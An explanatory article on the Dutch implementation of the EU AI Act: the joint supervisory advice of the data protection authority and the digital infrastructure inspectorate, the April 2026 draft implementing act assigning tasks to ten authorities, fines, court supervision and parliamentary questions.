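# Dutch implementation of the EU AI Act: supervisory structure and Tweede Kamer debates

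## What the AI Act requires of the Netherlands

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, but national regulators do most of the enforcement through checks, orders and fines. Each member state has to choose these regulators, give them powers and fund them. The Netherlands needs an implementing act (Uitvoeringswet) to do this. The government published a draft on 20 April 2026, after missing the EU's August 2025 deadline for naming the regulators.

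### The Act's categories

The AI Act's rules become stricter as the possible harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights grows. Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring. In a letter to parliament, State Secretary Aerdts of Economic Affairs gave manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images as other examples (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026).

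The list of bans in Article 5 grew in 2026 with the "AI omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider (roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) breaks the new ban if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer (an organisation that uses the system) breaks it only by using the system to produce such material.

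High-risk AI is legal, but providers and deployers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Act defines high-risk systems in two annexes.

Annex I covers AI in products that EU product law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The Act applies directly to products in Section A of the annex. For products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, the requirements arrive later, through the rules for each sector. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B three months after the Dutch government published its draft, leaving eleven product laws in Section A. It also narrowed what counts as a safety component, excluding AI that only adds convenience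 or improves performance unless its failure would endanger people.

Annex III lists about thirty uses of AI in eight areas:

- biometrics, including emotion recognition;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and vocational training;
- employment and personnel management;
- essential private and public services, among them benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls;
- law enforcement;
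- migration, asylum and border control;
- the administration of justice and democratic processes.

If a provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls within one of these areas, the high-risk requirements do not apply. The provider must still document its reasoning, which regulators can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database.

Lighter transparency duties apply to AI that interacts with people directly or produces content. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, that a system is reading their emotions, or that a video is a deepfake. The last category is general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which developers can build into many different applications.

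### What the European Commission supervises itself

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. For the other categories, the 2024 Act relied mainly on the member states. The omnibus changed this division. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the Commission's proposal as further centralisation of enforcement, and the adopted version largely keeps that direction.

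The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, now also has exclusive competence to supervise AI systems built with a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National regulators remain responsible for some systems in the first category, namely AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems from law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions.

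The AI Office has exclusive competence over the provider, and over a deployer only if it belongs to the same group. If a Dutch municipality uses a large American company's chatbot to help decide on benefits, the AI Office may therefore supervise the company while a Dutch regulator supervises the municipality. A Dutch regulator that suspects the company of an infringement can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will use its powers.

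### What each member state has to arrange

Article 70 contains the main institutional duties. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, every member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, and these authorities must work independently and impartially.

A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems comply and acts when they do not. It can demand full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the data its provider used for training and testing. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. The authority also reports to the Commission each year on prohibited practices and the measures it took.

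A notifying authority has a narrower job, which is to approve and monitor the outside assessors that must certify some high-risk systems. It reports approved assessors, known as notified bodies, to the Commission. Most of this work concerns products, for which such authorities already exist. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor; providers in the other seven areas assess their own systems.

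One market surveillance authority has to serve as the single point of contact for the public, other member states and the Commission. Under the omnibus, requests to the AI Office also go through this authority.

Article 70(3) requires member states to give their authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources", including enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Member states must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years, starting in August 2025. The article sets no minimum budget or headcount, so governments can argue about what "adequate" means.

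Article 77 concerns public bodies that already protect fundamental rights under EU law. The original text (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) required member states to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024. The Dutch cabinet's list, published that autumn, includes the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the data protection authority and several judicial bodies.

Being on the list gives an authority a right to information about AI systems but no power to enforce the AI Act. Under the omnibus, a fundamental rights authority now sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. This makes the right hard to use in a country that has not yet given its market surveillance authorities their powers, although fundamental rights authorities keep any powers they have under other laws.

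Member states must also open at least one regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a new AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the regulators, who advise it on how to comply. Aerdts told the Tweede Kamer that the Dutch version would offer legal and technical advice, but no computing facilities or data, and that regulators would not be able to suspend the rules.

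### Where Article 74 limits the choice of regulator

A member state may give all of this work to one regulator or divide it among many, but its freedom to choose varies by area, as the European Commission's *Article 74* page shows.

By default, the authority that already supervises a product in Section A of Annex I also supervises the AI in it. For example, the body that checks whether a toy is safe also checks the toy's AI. For high-risk AI that financial institutions use in direct connection with their services, the default supervisor is the existing financial supervisor. A government may depart from either default "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination between the bodies involved, but the Dutch cabinet saw no reason to do so.

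The rules are stricter for law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes. In these areas, a member state must choose a data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions as the supervisor. Those conditions come from the EU directive on data protection in police work, which requires the authority to be completely independent and take instructions from no one. An inspectorate inside a ministry would struggle to meet them. Supervision must also not interfere with the independence of the courts, which complicates the choice of a regulator for AI that judges use.

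Article 74 does not prescribe a regulator for the prohibited practices as a whole, the transparency duties, education, employment or most public services. These areas affect many people, and several have no existing regulator that would be an obvious choice.

### Dates and penalties

The Act takes effect in stages. EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) gives the original timetable, and EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, has the amended dates adopted in July 2026.

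| What applies | Original date | Date after the AI omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Designation of national authorities; rules on penalties and general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General date of application, including the transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with a transition for older generative systems |
| New bans on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |
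| National regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, van Weel (2025) told the Tweede Kamer that the Commission had originally proposed starting the high-risk rules six or twelve months after it decided that standards and other support were ready, with the dates now in the table as the latest possible ones. Parliament and the Council dropped that mechanism and fixed the dates. The delay is 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I.

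The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to the member states' "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". The postponement gave countries without a working system of supervision, including the Netherlands, more time before most of the work begins. It did not change the original prohibitions, which had applied since February 2025, or the general start date of the transparency duties. The law firm COBALT stressed the latter point in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The only extension on transparency was for providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text and were on the market before 2 August 2026. These providers had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial.

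The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. That is a long transition for the Netherlands, where much of the political concern is about algorithms in government.

The heaviest fines are for prohibited practices. Article 99(3), which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, sets the maximum at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Dutch companies have had to obey the bans since February 2025, but member states have to write the penalties into national law, so a Dutch regulator can fine a company under the AI Act only once the implementing act is in force.

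### The Dutch regulators and the Tweede Kamer

Two existing bodies led the preparations for Dutch supervision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, is independent of the ministries. By 2023 it had been enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for five years. It could already act against an algorithm that processed personal data unlawfully, unfairly or without enough transparency.

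In January 2023 the AP also became the country's coordinating supervisor of algorithms and set up a new department, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA). The political background was the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. One of its risk models had used nationality as a factor. The coalition agreement of December 2021 then promised an algorithm watchdog, and the DCA was a modest version of it. The DCA tracked risks across sectors and brought regulators together to work on common interpretations of the rules. It could not give orders to other regulators, and it could not fine companies under a general law on algorithms because no such law yet applied.

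The Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) had a more technical background. It belongs to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and was called Agentschap Telecom until January 2023. It supervises telecom networks, digital infrastructure and radio equipment, so it knew product rules and technical standards well. It could also already look into algorithms that affected the stability of a telecom network. The cabinet later asked the DCA and the RDI to advise jointly on how to organise supervision of the AI Act.

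Parliament scrutinises all this mainly through the Digital Affairs committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. In a committee debate, members question the responsible minister or state secretary in person. They cannot table motions there, but they can ask for a short plenary debate afterwards to do so. An adopted motion puts political pressure on the government but is not legally binding. The committee can also hold a written consultation (schriftelijk overleg), in which party groups submit questions about a government letter and the minister answers in writing.

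Ministers often make promises (toezeggingen) during these exchanges, and the house records them so that members can follow up. Aerdts's letter of April 2026 resulted from the government's promise on 29 September 2025 to inform the house once the cabinet had decided how to organise supervision.

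## The joint advice of the AP and the RDI, 2023 to 2024

The Minister of Economic Affairs and the State Secretary for Digitalisation asked for the joint advice while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The AP and the RDI answered in three letters, dated 7 November 2023, 16 May 2024 and 7 November 2024.

The AP was already coordinating supervision of algorithms through the DCA, and the RDI was chairing a national working group on AI with more than 20 regulators. The RDI told members of parliament about the group in its *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, written for a round table in October 2024.

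The other regulators contributed through workshops, knowledge sessions and exchanges of notes, and their directors met regularly. Two bodies approved each letter before it went to the ministries: the Inspectieraad (the council of the national inspectorates) and the Algorithm and AI Chamber of the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders (SDT), the digital regulators' cooperation platform. The chamber began meeting in May 2023 and had met ten times by October 2024, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024).

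These approvals carry some weight because the AP and the RDI recommended large roles for themselves. The inspectorates that might have gained powers under another design could have objected, but their council agreed to the text. It is less clear how enthusiastic each inspectorate was.

### Two options for Annex III

The first letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI's *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (2023), was a rough outline, since the text of the Act could still change. For example, the annex on AI in regulated products is Annex II in the letter but Annex I in the final Act.

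Five Dutch regulators already carried out market surveillance of products, and the AP and the RDI proposed that these regulators also supervise the AI in those products. Supervision was harder to assign for the areas in Annex III because most of them, apart from critical infrastructure, lay outside the five regulators' remit.

The AP and the RDI described two options. The first was to assign each area to the sectoral regulator closest to it. The education inspectorate, for example, would supervise AI for marking exams and the companies that develop it. The second was to appoint one broad market surveillance authority, which would draw on the sectoral regulators' knowledge but take the formal decisions itself.

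The government could choose differently for each area, but some areas, such as access to public services, did not correspond to any one sectoral regulator. The government would therefore have to set up and fund a broad authority even if it gave most areas to other regulators, which gave the second option an advantage from the start.

The first letter suggested that the AP coordinate supervision of Annex III and build up general expertise on fundamental rights, and that the RDI coordinate supervision of products and build up general expertise on product supervision. A coordinator would help the other regulators but would not take over their cases. Each regulator still had to work out whether the new task suited its existing mission. The letter did not say who the broad authority should be.

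### The second letter chooses the AP

For the second letter, the regulators went through Annex III area by area, comparing each candidate's goals, mandate and powers with what the Act would require. The letter is an annex to the final advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), and contains the following division.

| Annex III area | Sectoral regulators involved | Proposed market surveillance authority |
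|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | RDI | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI; transport and environment inspectorate (ILT) | RDI or ILT, depending on the sector |
| Education | Education inspectorate | AP |
| Employment | Labour inspectorate | AP |
| Public benefits and services | Labour inspectorate; inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs | AP |
| Credit scoring; life and health insurance | Financial markets authority (AFM); central bank (DNB) | AFM and DNB for financial services, AP for other cases |
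| Emergency calls | Health inspectorate; justice inspectorate | AP |
| Law enforcement; migration and borders | Justice inspectorate | AP |
| Justice and democratic processes | None | AP, with a reservation about the courts |

In critical infrastructure, the ILT would usually supervise road traffic and water, and the RDI digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity. In borderline cases, the two would agree on the most practical approach.

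The financial exception followed the Act's default. The regulators also supported it on practical grounds, because the Act overlaps with financial law and, on some points, a bank that meets the financial rules also counts as meeting the AI rules. They thought only a single supervisor could properly apply the two sets of rules together.

The regulators proposed the AP as supervisor for the courts. It met the Act's conditions for this area, but they left open how it could supervise without interfering with judges' independence. The cabinet later adopted most of the advice, as Aerdts wrote in the letter *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), but it chose other supervisors for the courts.

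In the second letter, the regulators also recommended that the AP supervise all the prohibited practices. Most of these are closely related to uses in Annex III. Some forms of emotion recognition, for instance, are banned, while others are high-risk. The scraping of facial images raises questions that the AP already handled under the GDPR. The AP was a less obvious choice for manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, because the consumer authority, the ACM, already enforced related rules. The regulators still preferred the AP, provided it worked closely with the ACM. In the third letter they made an exception for financial institutions, whose manipulative or exploitative AI the AFM would supervise.

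### Few authorities or many

The main argument for concentrating tasks at the AP is that a market surveillance authority must also supervise the companies that develop, import and distribute AI systems. An education inspectorate knows schools, but the companies that supply a school's software may have no other connection with education. The authority must also be able to take a system off the market everywhere, which is different work from checking how one school uses it.

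Sectoral regulators would therefore have needed a wider mandate and new powers, and would have had to supervise new kinds of organisations. They would also have needed AI specialists and knowledge of fundamental rights well beyond their own fields, including privacy, equal treatment and legal protection. The AP and the RDI concluded that this expansion would be costly and fit poorly with the regulators' existing role.

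AP chairman Aleid Wolfsen gave another reason in *AP and RDI* (2024), an AP press release about the second letter. He said that companies that develop high-risk AI often sell it in several sectors, so a single authority has a better overview. For example, if a company sells similar assessment software to schools and employers, one investigation could cover both products.

Some of this argument also applies to the AP, which was not a market surveillance authority in 2024 either. The AP and the RDI acknowledged that it had to be equipped for the role. The AI Act's methods come from product safety law, which works differently from the GDPR. The AP planned to keep the new task separate and recognisable within its organisation, as it had done with the DCA. Concentrating supervision therefore still required building a new kind of regulator, but only one instead of several.

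The argument is also weaker for some inspectorates. The labour inspectorate already carried out market surveillance of lifts and professional machines, and the health inspectorate of medical devices, so both knew how to deal with manufacturers and recalls. Recruitment software would still have brought the labour inspectorate a new group of companies and different risks.

The AP lacked knowledge of the sectors. The education inspectorate sees what happens when a school relies on a test, and the labour inspectorate sees how employers treat their staff. Employers' organisations considered this knowledge decisive. Focco Vijselaar, managing director of the employers' federation VNO-NCW, had argued for supervision within existing sectoral frameworks a month before the first letter. In *Het belang van toezicht op AI voor de industrie*, Vijselaar (2023) wrote that assessing AI that improves transport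 logistics takes different knowledge from assessing AI that supports surgery. Under his proposal, horizontal regulators would lead only on AI without a specific sector, such as generative AI. He also wanted to detach the DCA from the AP so that it could coordinate more independently.

Vijselaar's surgery example fits the eventual advice quite well, because medical devices stay with the health inspectorate. The disagreement was about areas such as education and employment, where the AP and the RDI tried to make up for the AP's lack of sector knowledge through cooperation. Sectoral regulators would pass on risks they noticed and help set market surveillance priorities, and staff could move temporarily between organisations. The sectoral regulators would also keep their existing powers over schools, employers and public bodies.

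A footnote in the third letter gives a hypothetical example of why a say in priorities may not be enough. Nearly all Dutch secondary schools use the same AI system to assess pupils, and it turns out to break the rules and possibly to discriminate. The market surveillance authority could tell the producer to recall and repair the system, and restrict its sale and use until it was fixed, so schools would suddenly have to do without it. The AP would have the power to intervene, but the education inspectorate would know better whether schools could cope in the middle of an exam period. The regulators proposed coordinating the intervention so that teaching could continue, but they had not yet agreed how to settle a disagreement.

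The AP and the RDI emphasised different parts of their joint advice in public. For the October 2024 round table, the RDI asked members of parliament to put the sectoral regulator first, arguing that it could weigh the risks best. The AP emphasised the proposal to make it the authority in many areas. The advice can support both descriptions because it leaves products, finance and critical infrastructure to sectoral regulators and gives the AP most of Annex III and the bans.

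### Products, assessors and the RDI's catch-all role

The third letter completed the design. For Annex I, it kept the five existing product regulators:

- the food and consumer product safety authority (NVWA) for toys, gas appliances, and consumer machines and protective equipment;
- the labour inspectorate (NLA) for lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, and professional machines and protective equipment;
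- the ILT for pleasure boats and cableways;
- the RDI for radio equipment;
- the health inspectorate (IGJ) for medical devices, including diagnostic tests.

The ILT would also supervise all of Section B except civil aviation security, for which the regulators still had to find out whether a suitable authority existed.

Each product regulator would need enough knowledge to judge how AI affects its own products. The RDI would help with harder technical questions and make sure there were no gaps between the regulators' domains. If an AI system went beyond one regulator's domain, the RDI would take up the case in consultation with the others, and might enforce the rules itself or leave part of that to them. The RDI would need new legal powers for this, and the regulators left the details for later.

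The AP and the RDI gave an example of how such a gap can arise. The NLA supervises machines for professional use. If the AI in such a machine fails and makes food unsafe, the problem also concerns the NVWA, which supervises food safety. They wrote that it was not yet clear who would be responsible under the machinery rules.

Their proposals allow two answers. The division of products gives the formal decision to the regulator whose existing task is closest, which suggests the NLA. It would investigate the machine and deal with its manufacturer, while the NVWA dealt with the unsafe food under food law. The catch-all rule suggests the RDI, because the case goes beyond one domain. But the RDI would still need the NLA's knowledge of machines and the NVWA's knowledge of food, and the manufacturer might face questions from three regulators about one defect. The advice does not specify which rule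 takes precedence.

This matters because the regulators had promised to deal with the Act's complexity among themselves rather than pass it on to the organisations they supervise. The omnibus has since moved machinery to Section B, so the Act no longer applies directly to the machine in the example. The NVWA and the NLA also share supervision of protective equipment, where the same question can arise.

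The regulators again wanted to keep existing arrangements for approving the outside assessors that certify products. The health ministry, for instance, would continue to approve assessors of medical devices, with advice from the health inspectorate. The RDI would approve assessors that wanted to work only under the AI Act and would handle applications that crossed several domains. The regulators called this supporting role a "bezemfunctie" (literally "broom function"), meaning that the RDI would handle whatever the others did not cover.

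### Models, transparency and cooperation

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but the regulators still expected plenty of related work at national level. Companies build these models into their own systems, which a national authority cannot judge without understanding the models. The AI Office also had restricted powers over some open-source models, and there were already too many models for it to check them all. The AP and the RDI would therefore coordinate Dutch expertise on general-purpose AI and help other regulators with it.

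The regulators considered dividing supervision of the transparency duties along the lines of Annexes I and III. They rejected this because many of the systems, such as a municipality's chatbot or an image generator, are not high-risk, and the government would still have to find another authority for them. They recommended the AP as supervisor, except for financial institutions, which the AFM and DNB would supervise. The AP would have to work with the ACM, which enforces the EU's rules for online platforms, and with the media regulator, since both also deal with misleading content.

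Cooperation among the regulators needs a legal basis. Market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights authorities can rely partly on the AI Act to exchange information, but sectoral inspectorates without a formal role under the Act mostly cannot. For example, the AP might discover a problem in school software and be unable to share all it knows with the education inspectorate. The AP and the RDI asked for the implementing act to include a broad basis for sharing information and a basis for one cooperation agreement among all the regulators, with separate agreements between pairs of them where necessary.

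The main agreement would cover incidents, current investigations, overlapping powers and disagreements. It could prevent two regulators from asking a company for the same documents. Data sharing would still have limits, and the regulators mentioned personal data, trade secrets and the financial supervision restrictions that bind the AFM and DNB.

National representatives meet in the European AI Board, which promotes consistent application of the Act. The AP and the RDI proposed to run a national secretariat that would prepare the Dutch contribution. The secretariat would have a legal basis so that the other regulators could count on being involved. The AP and the RDI also offered to coordinate the regulatory sandbox. The authority likely to supervise a system later would lead its sandbox project.

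### Money and urgent tasks

All three letters made the new tasks conditional on enough money and staff, but none contained an estimate. For products, the regulators explained that they could not yet count how many companies each of them would have to supervise, because the AI Act and the product laws use different terms for the companies involved. Feasibility tests would have to establish the costs later.

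The source of funding was also a problem. Dutch regulators normally receive their budgets through the ministry responsible for their field, so AI supervision would depend on several ministries each paying their share. In the second letter, the regulators warned that this could leave the work only partly funded, especially at the sectoral inspectorates. The RDI suggested central, government-wide funding and pointed out that the Tweede Kamer, which has power over the budget, might have a role.

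The Ministry of Economic Affairs gave the RDI and the DCA a combined €3.1 million in 2024 to prepare for supervision of the Act, according to Minister Beljaarts. He gave the figure on 9 September 2024 in a written answer to Rajkowski, a member of the Tweede Kamer, who had asked what the government could do about AI risks before the Act fully applied (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*).

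The DCA also had a separate budget for its existing work on algorithms, which was €2 million in 2024 according to Privacy Company's *Scenario's algoritmetoezicht* (2022). The €3.1 million went to the two coordinators and did not fund the other inspectorates, although the design relied on their knowledge and time.

The regulators ended their third letter with three urgent requests. They asked the government to designate the market surveillance authorities, above all for the prohibited practices; to notify the Commission of the fundamental rights authorities, which in their view included at least the AP and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights; and to create the legal basis for cooperation and data sharing. The EU deadline for listing the fundamental rights authorities had passed five days earlier, and the prohibitions would apply in less than three months.

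## The draft implementing act and its ten authorities

The government published the draft on 20 April 2026 and invited comments until 1 June. State Secretary Aerdts explained the proposed system in a letter also dated 20 April, which appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). The Dutch government's *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* contains the articles that would give the system legal force. The letter and the articles differ on a few points, and the text could still change before the bill went to parliament.

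Because the AI Act applies directly, the draft adds little to what companies must do. In a summary for Conventus Law, Puck van den Bosch of the law firm Bird & Bird wrote that the government wanted a "pure and low-burden" implementation and added no national requirements. Most of the draft concerns which regulator may act and with what powers.

### Who would supervise what

| Authority | Proposed tasks |
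|---|---|
| AP | Most of Annex III; prohibited practices and transparency duties, except for parts of the financial sector |
| RDI | Radio equipment; part of critical infrastructure |
| Transport and environment inspectorate (ILT) | Pleasure boats and cableways; part of critical infrastructure |
| Financial markets authority (AFM) | Credit scoring, insurance pricing, transparency and some prohibitions at financial institutions |
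| Central bank (DNB) | Credit scoring and insurance pricing at financial institutions, with a further role that differs between the letter and the draft |
| Food and consumer product safety authority (NVWA) | Toys, gas appliances, consumer machines and protective equipment |
| Labour inspectorate (NLA) | Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, professional machines and protective equipment |
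| Health inspectorate (IGJ) | Medical devices, including diagnostic tests |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI used in judicial work by the Supreme Court, most other courts and the procurator general's own office |
| President of the Council of State's judicial division | AI used in that division's judicial work |

The inspectorates belong to ministries, so the draft usually gives the formal powers to the responsible minister. For example, it names the Minister of Economic Affairs where Aerdts's letter names the RDI.

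In June 2026, five party groups on the Digital Affairs committee sent written questions about the design. The Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) lists the questions without the state secretary's answers, but the draft contains answers to some of them.

The liberal-conservative VVD asked why the cabinet wanted to spread supervision over ten authorities. It thought the letter described this choice without justifying it. The letter does justify it, on the grounds that companies would keep dealing with regulators they already know. The AP would take the areas without an obvious regulator, to prevent further fragmentation.

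The number of authorities also follows largely from the AI Act. Its defaults give supervisory roles to the five existing product regulators and the two financial supervisors. The AP is the eighth authority, and the two judicial supervisors bring the total to ten. To have far fewer, the cabinet would have had to depart from the defaults, for instance by having one regulator check a lift and another check the lift's AI.

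### A separate route for products

Article 1.2 of the draft excludes high-risk AI in Annex I products from the general chapters on supervision and enforcement. The draft instead amends five existing laws. The Telecommunications Act would cover AI in radio equipment, and the Commodities Act (Warenwet) would cover toys, lifts and most other products. The other three laws would cover medical devices, cableways and pleasure boats, respectively.

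For a lift with an AI safety component, the labour inspectorate would therefore work under the law it already uses for lifts, with the AI Act's requirements and fines added. The exception applies only to the high-risk rules, so if the AI in a toy manipulated children in a prohibited way, the AP would enforce the prohibition while the NVWA supervised the toy.

This arrangement keeps product supervision together, but a change in the AI Act can then require changes in several Dutch laws. The draft's amendment of the Commodities Act still covers machinery, which the omnibus has since moved to Section B of Annex I. Aerdts had written that the cabinet would include omnibus changes in the bill where necessary.

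The bodies that approve outside assessors for products would also stay the same. They are mostly ministers, with inspectorate officials doing the work. For biometrics, the draft names the Minister of Economic Affairs as notifying authority, and RDI officials would assess the applications. The minister's role does not cover biometric systems for the police, immigration or asylum authorities. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the AI Act assigns it to the market surveillance authority, which in the Netherlands would be the AP.

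### Powers and fines

Chapter 3 sets out inspectors' powers over AI outside Annex I products. Inspectors could obtain or use an AI system under a false identity to see how it treats an ordinary customer. They would have to record afterwards why this was necessary and what they did. They could also enter a home without the resident's consent, but only with prior authorisation from an examining magistrate.

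An authority could order a company to correct a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If a system posed a serious risk and no other effective remedy existed, the authority could order whoever controlled a website to remove content, restrict access or show users a warning. Such an order would also need a magistrate's authorisation and could not lead to internet traffic being blocked or filtered. The authority could charge its costs to the company involved.

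The AI Act sets the maximum fines. Prohibited practices carry the highest fines. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information carries up to €7.5 million or 1%. The draft contains no fine for breaches of Article 4, which concerns employees' knowledge of AI, but the authorities could enforce that article through orders.

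The AFM would also be unable to publish warnings, measures or penalties under the new act, according to its feasibility test of the draft, *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026). It can publish them under existing financial law and, in its experience, doing so makes supervision much more effective. For example, the AFM could fine a lender for a faulty credit model under the new act but could not tell the lender's customers.

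### AI in the courts

The cabinet chose supervisors for the courts from within the judiciary. The procurator general heads the office that independently advises the Supreme Court on its cases. The procurator general and the president of the Council of State's judicial division already supervise the processing of personal data in judicial work.

Neither would have the powers in chapter 3, so they could not fine a court or order it to stop using a system. They would still have the right under the AI Act to see documentation. A person who believed that a court had broken the AI Act in its judicial work could ask the procurator general to bring the matter before the Supreme Court, which would decide in writing whether it had. The complaint could not concern the content of a judgment.

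This protects judges from outside interference but weakens enforcement. The procurator general would also supervise AI in their own office, although the Supreme Court would decide on complaints about it. The same category of Annex III also covers similar AI in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, but the draft names no supervisor for it.

### The AP's internal arrangement

The AP would supervise the AI Act and the GDPR as two separate tasks of equal standing. One board member other than the chairman would be responsible for the AI Act. The board could take a decision under the AI Act only if this member voted for it, but the member could not take decisions alone.

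The AP would also have to separate its AI Act staff from the staff who work on its other tasks, though both groups could share support services such as administration. The AP's existing advisory council would begin advising on trustworthy AI, including support for innovation.

If recruitment software discriminated against applicants and unlawfully processed their data, the AP would need the AI member's vote to withdraw the software under the AI Act, but not to impose a GDPR fine for the unlawful processing. The AP could therefore reach different conclusions under the two laws, and the draft does not specify how its board should reconcile them. The Christian democratic CDA asked how the arrangement would work in practice.

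The arrangement goes further than the AP's 2024 plan to keep the new task recognisable within its organisation. The employers wanted the DCA detached from the AP altogether, which the arrangement does not do.

The Minister of Economic Affairs could set policy rules for the AP on the sandbox and on cooperation with other regulators. These rules could not cover the AP's supervision of AI in law enforcement, migration and democratic processes, where the AI Act requires complete independence.

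### Coordination and disputes

The RDI would be the single point of contact. The CDA asked how companies and citizens would know which regulator to approach. Van den Bosch's summary mentions a digital portal for general enquiries and sandbox applications. The contact point could refer people to the right authority, which would still make the decisions.

The AP and the RDI would jointly coordinate supervision and help the other authorities with expertise and technical infrastructure. All the national authorities would have to sign a cooperation protocol and publish it in the official gazette. The protocol would have to contain agreements on interpreting the AI Act's terms as uniformly as possible.

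The social-liberal D66 asked whether the AP and the RDI could draw up joint guidelines, enforcement frameworks and supervisory agendas. Nothing in the draft prevents this, but neither regulator could impose its interpretation on the other authorities, so the guidelines would depend on their agreement.

The right-wing JA21 asked who would lead when powers overlap and who would settle disputes. The draft has no general rule for either. For example, an employer might use a medical device with AI to assess whether employees are fit for certain work. The health inspectorate would supervise the device, and the AP would supervise the employment decision. If the AP wanted the system withdrawn and the inspectorate thought a correction was enough, they would have to resolve the disagreement themselves. They could include a procedure for this in their protocol, but the draft does not require one.

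Inspectorates outside the ten, such as the education inspectorate, would not have to be part of the protocol. They could exchange information with a market surveillance authority once a ministerial regulation named both bodies, and only if the recipient needed the information for its legal tasks.

### The fundamental rights authorities

The cabinet had settled the list of fundamental rights authorities earlier, in a letter of 19 November 2024 in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2024). The list has six names:

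- the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, as the national human rights institute and equality body;
- the AP, as the data protection authority;
- the procurator general at the Supreme Court;
- the president of the Council of State's judicial division;
- the board of the Central Appeals Tribunal, which hears social security and civil service cases;
- the board of the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, which hears cases on economic regulation.

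The cabinet added the judicial bodies to the two that the AP and the RDI had recommended, because the judicial bodies supervise data protection in the courts' judicial work. It called the list provisional and was still examining whether other bodies belonged on it. Under the draft, the Minister of the Interior would be responsible for updating the list.

These authorities can request documentation and ask a market surveillance authority to have a high-risk system tested. The market surveillance authority must inform them of serious incidents and risks to fundamental rights. The AP, the procurator general and the president of the judicial division would have both roles.

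### One credit score, several supervisors

Suppose a bank uses AI to score a loan applicant's credit, and an energy supplier uses the same software to decide whether that person must pay a deposit. Both uses fall under credit scoring in Annex III.

The draft names the AFM, DNB and the AP for this category and leaves the exact division to a later ministerial regulation. In its feasibility test, the AFM assumed a division by licence. DNB licenses banks, so it would check whether a bank's scoring system met the requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. The AFM would check whether the bank's chatbot made clear that it was AI, and whether the bank used AI to manipulate customers. The AP would still supervise the bank under the GDPR.

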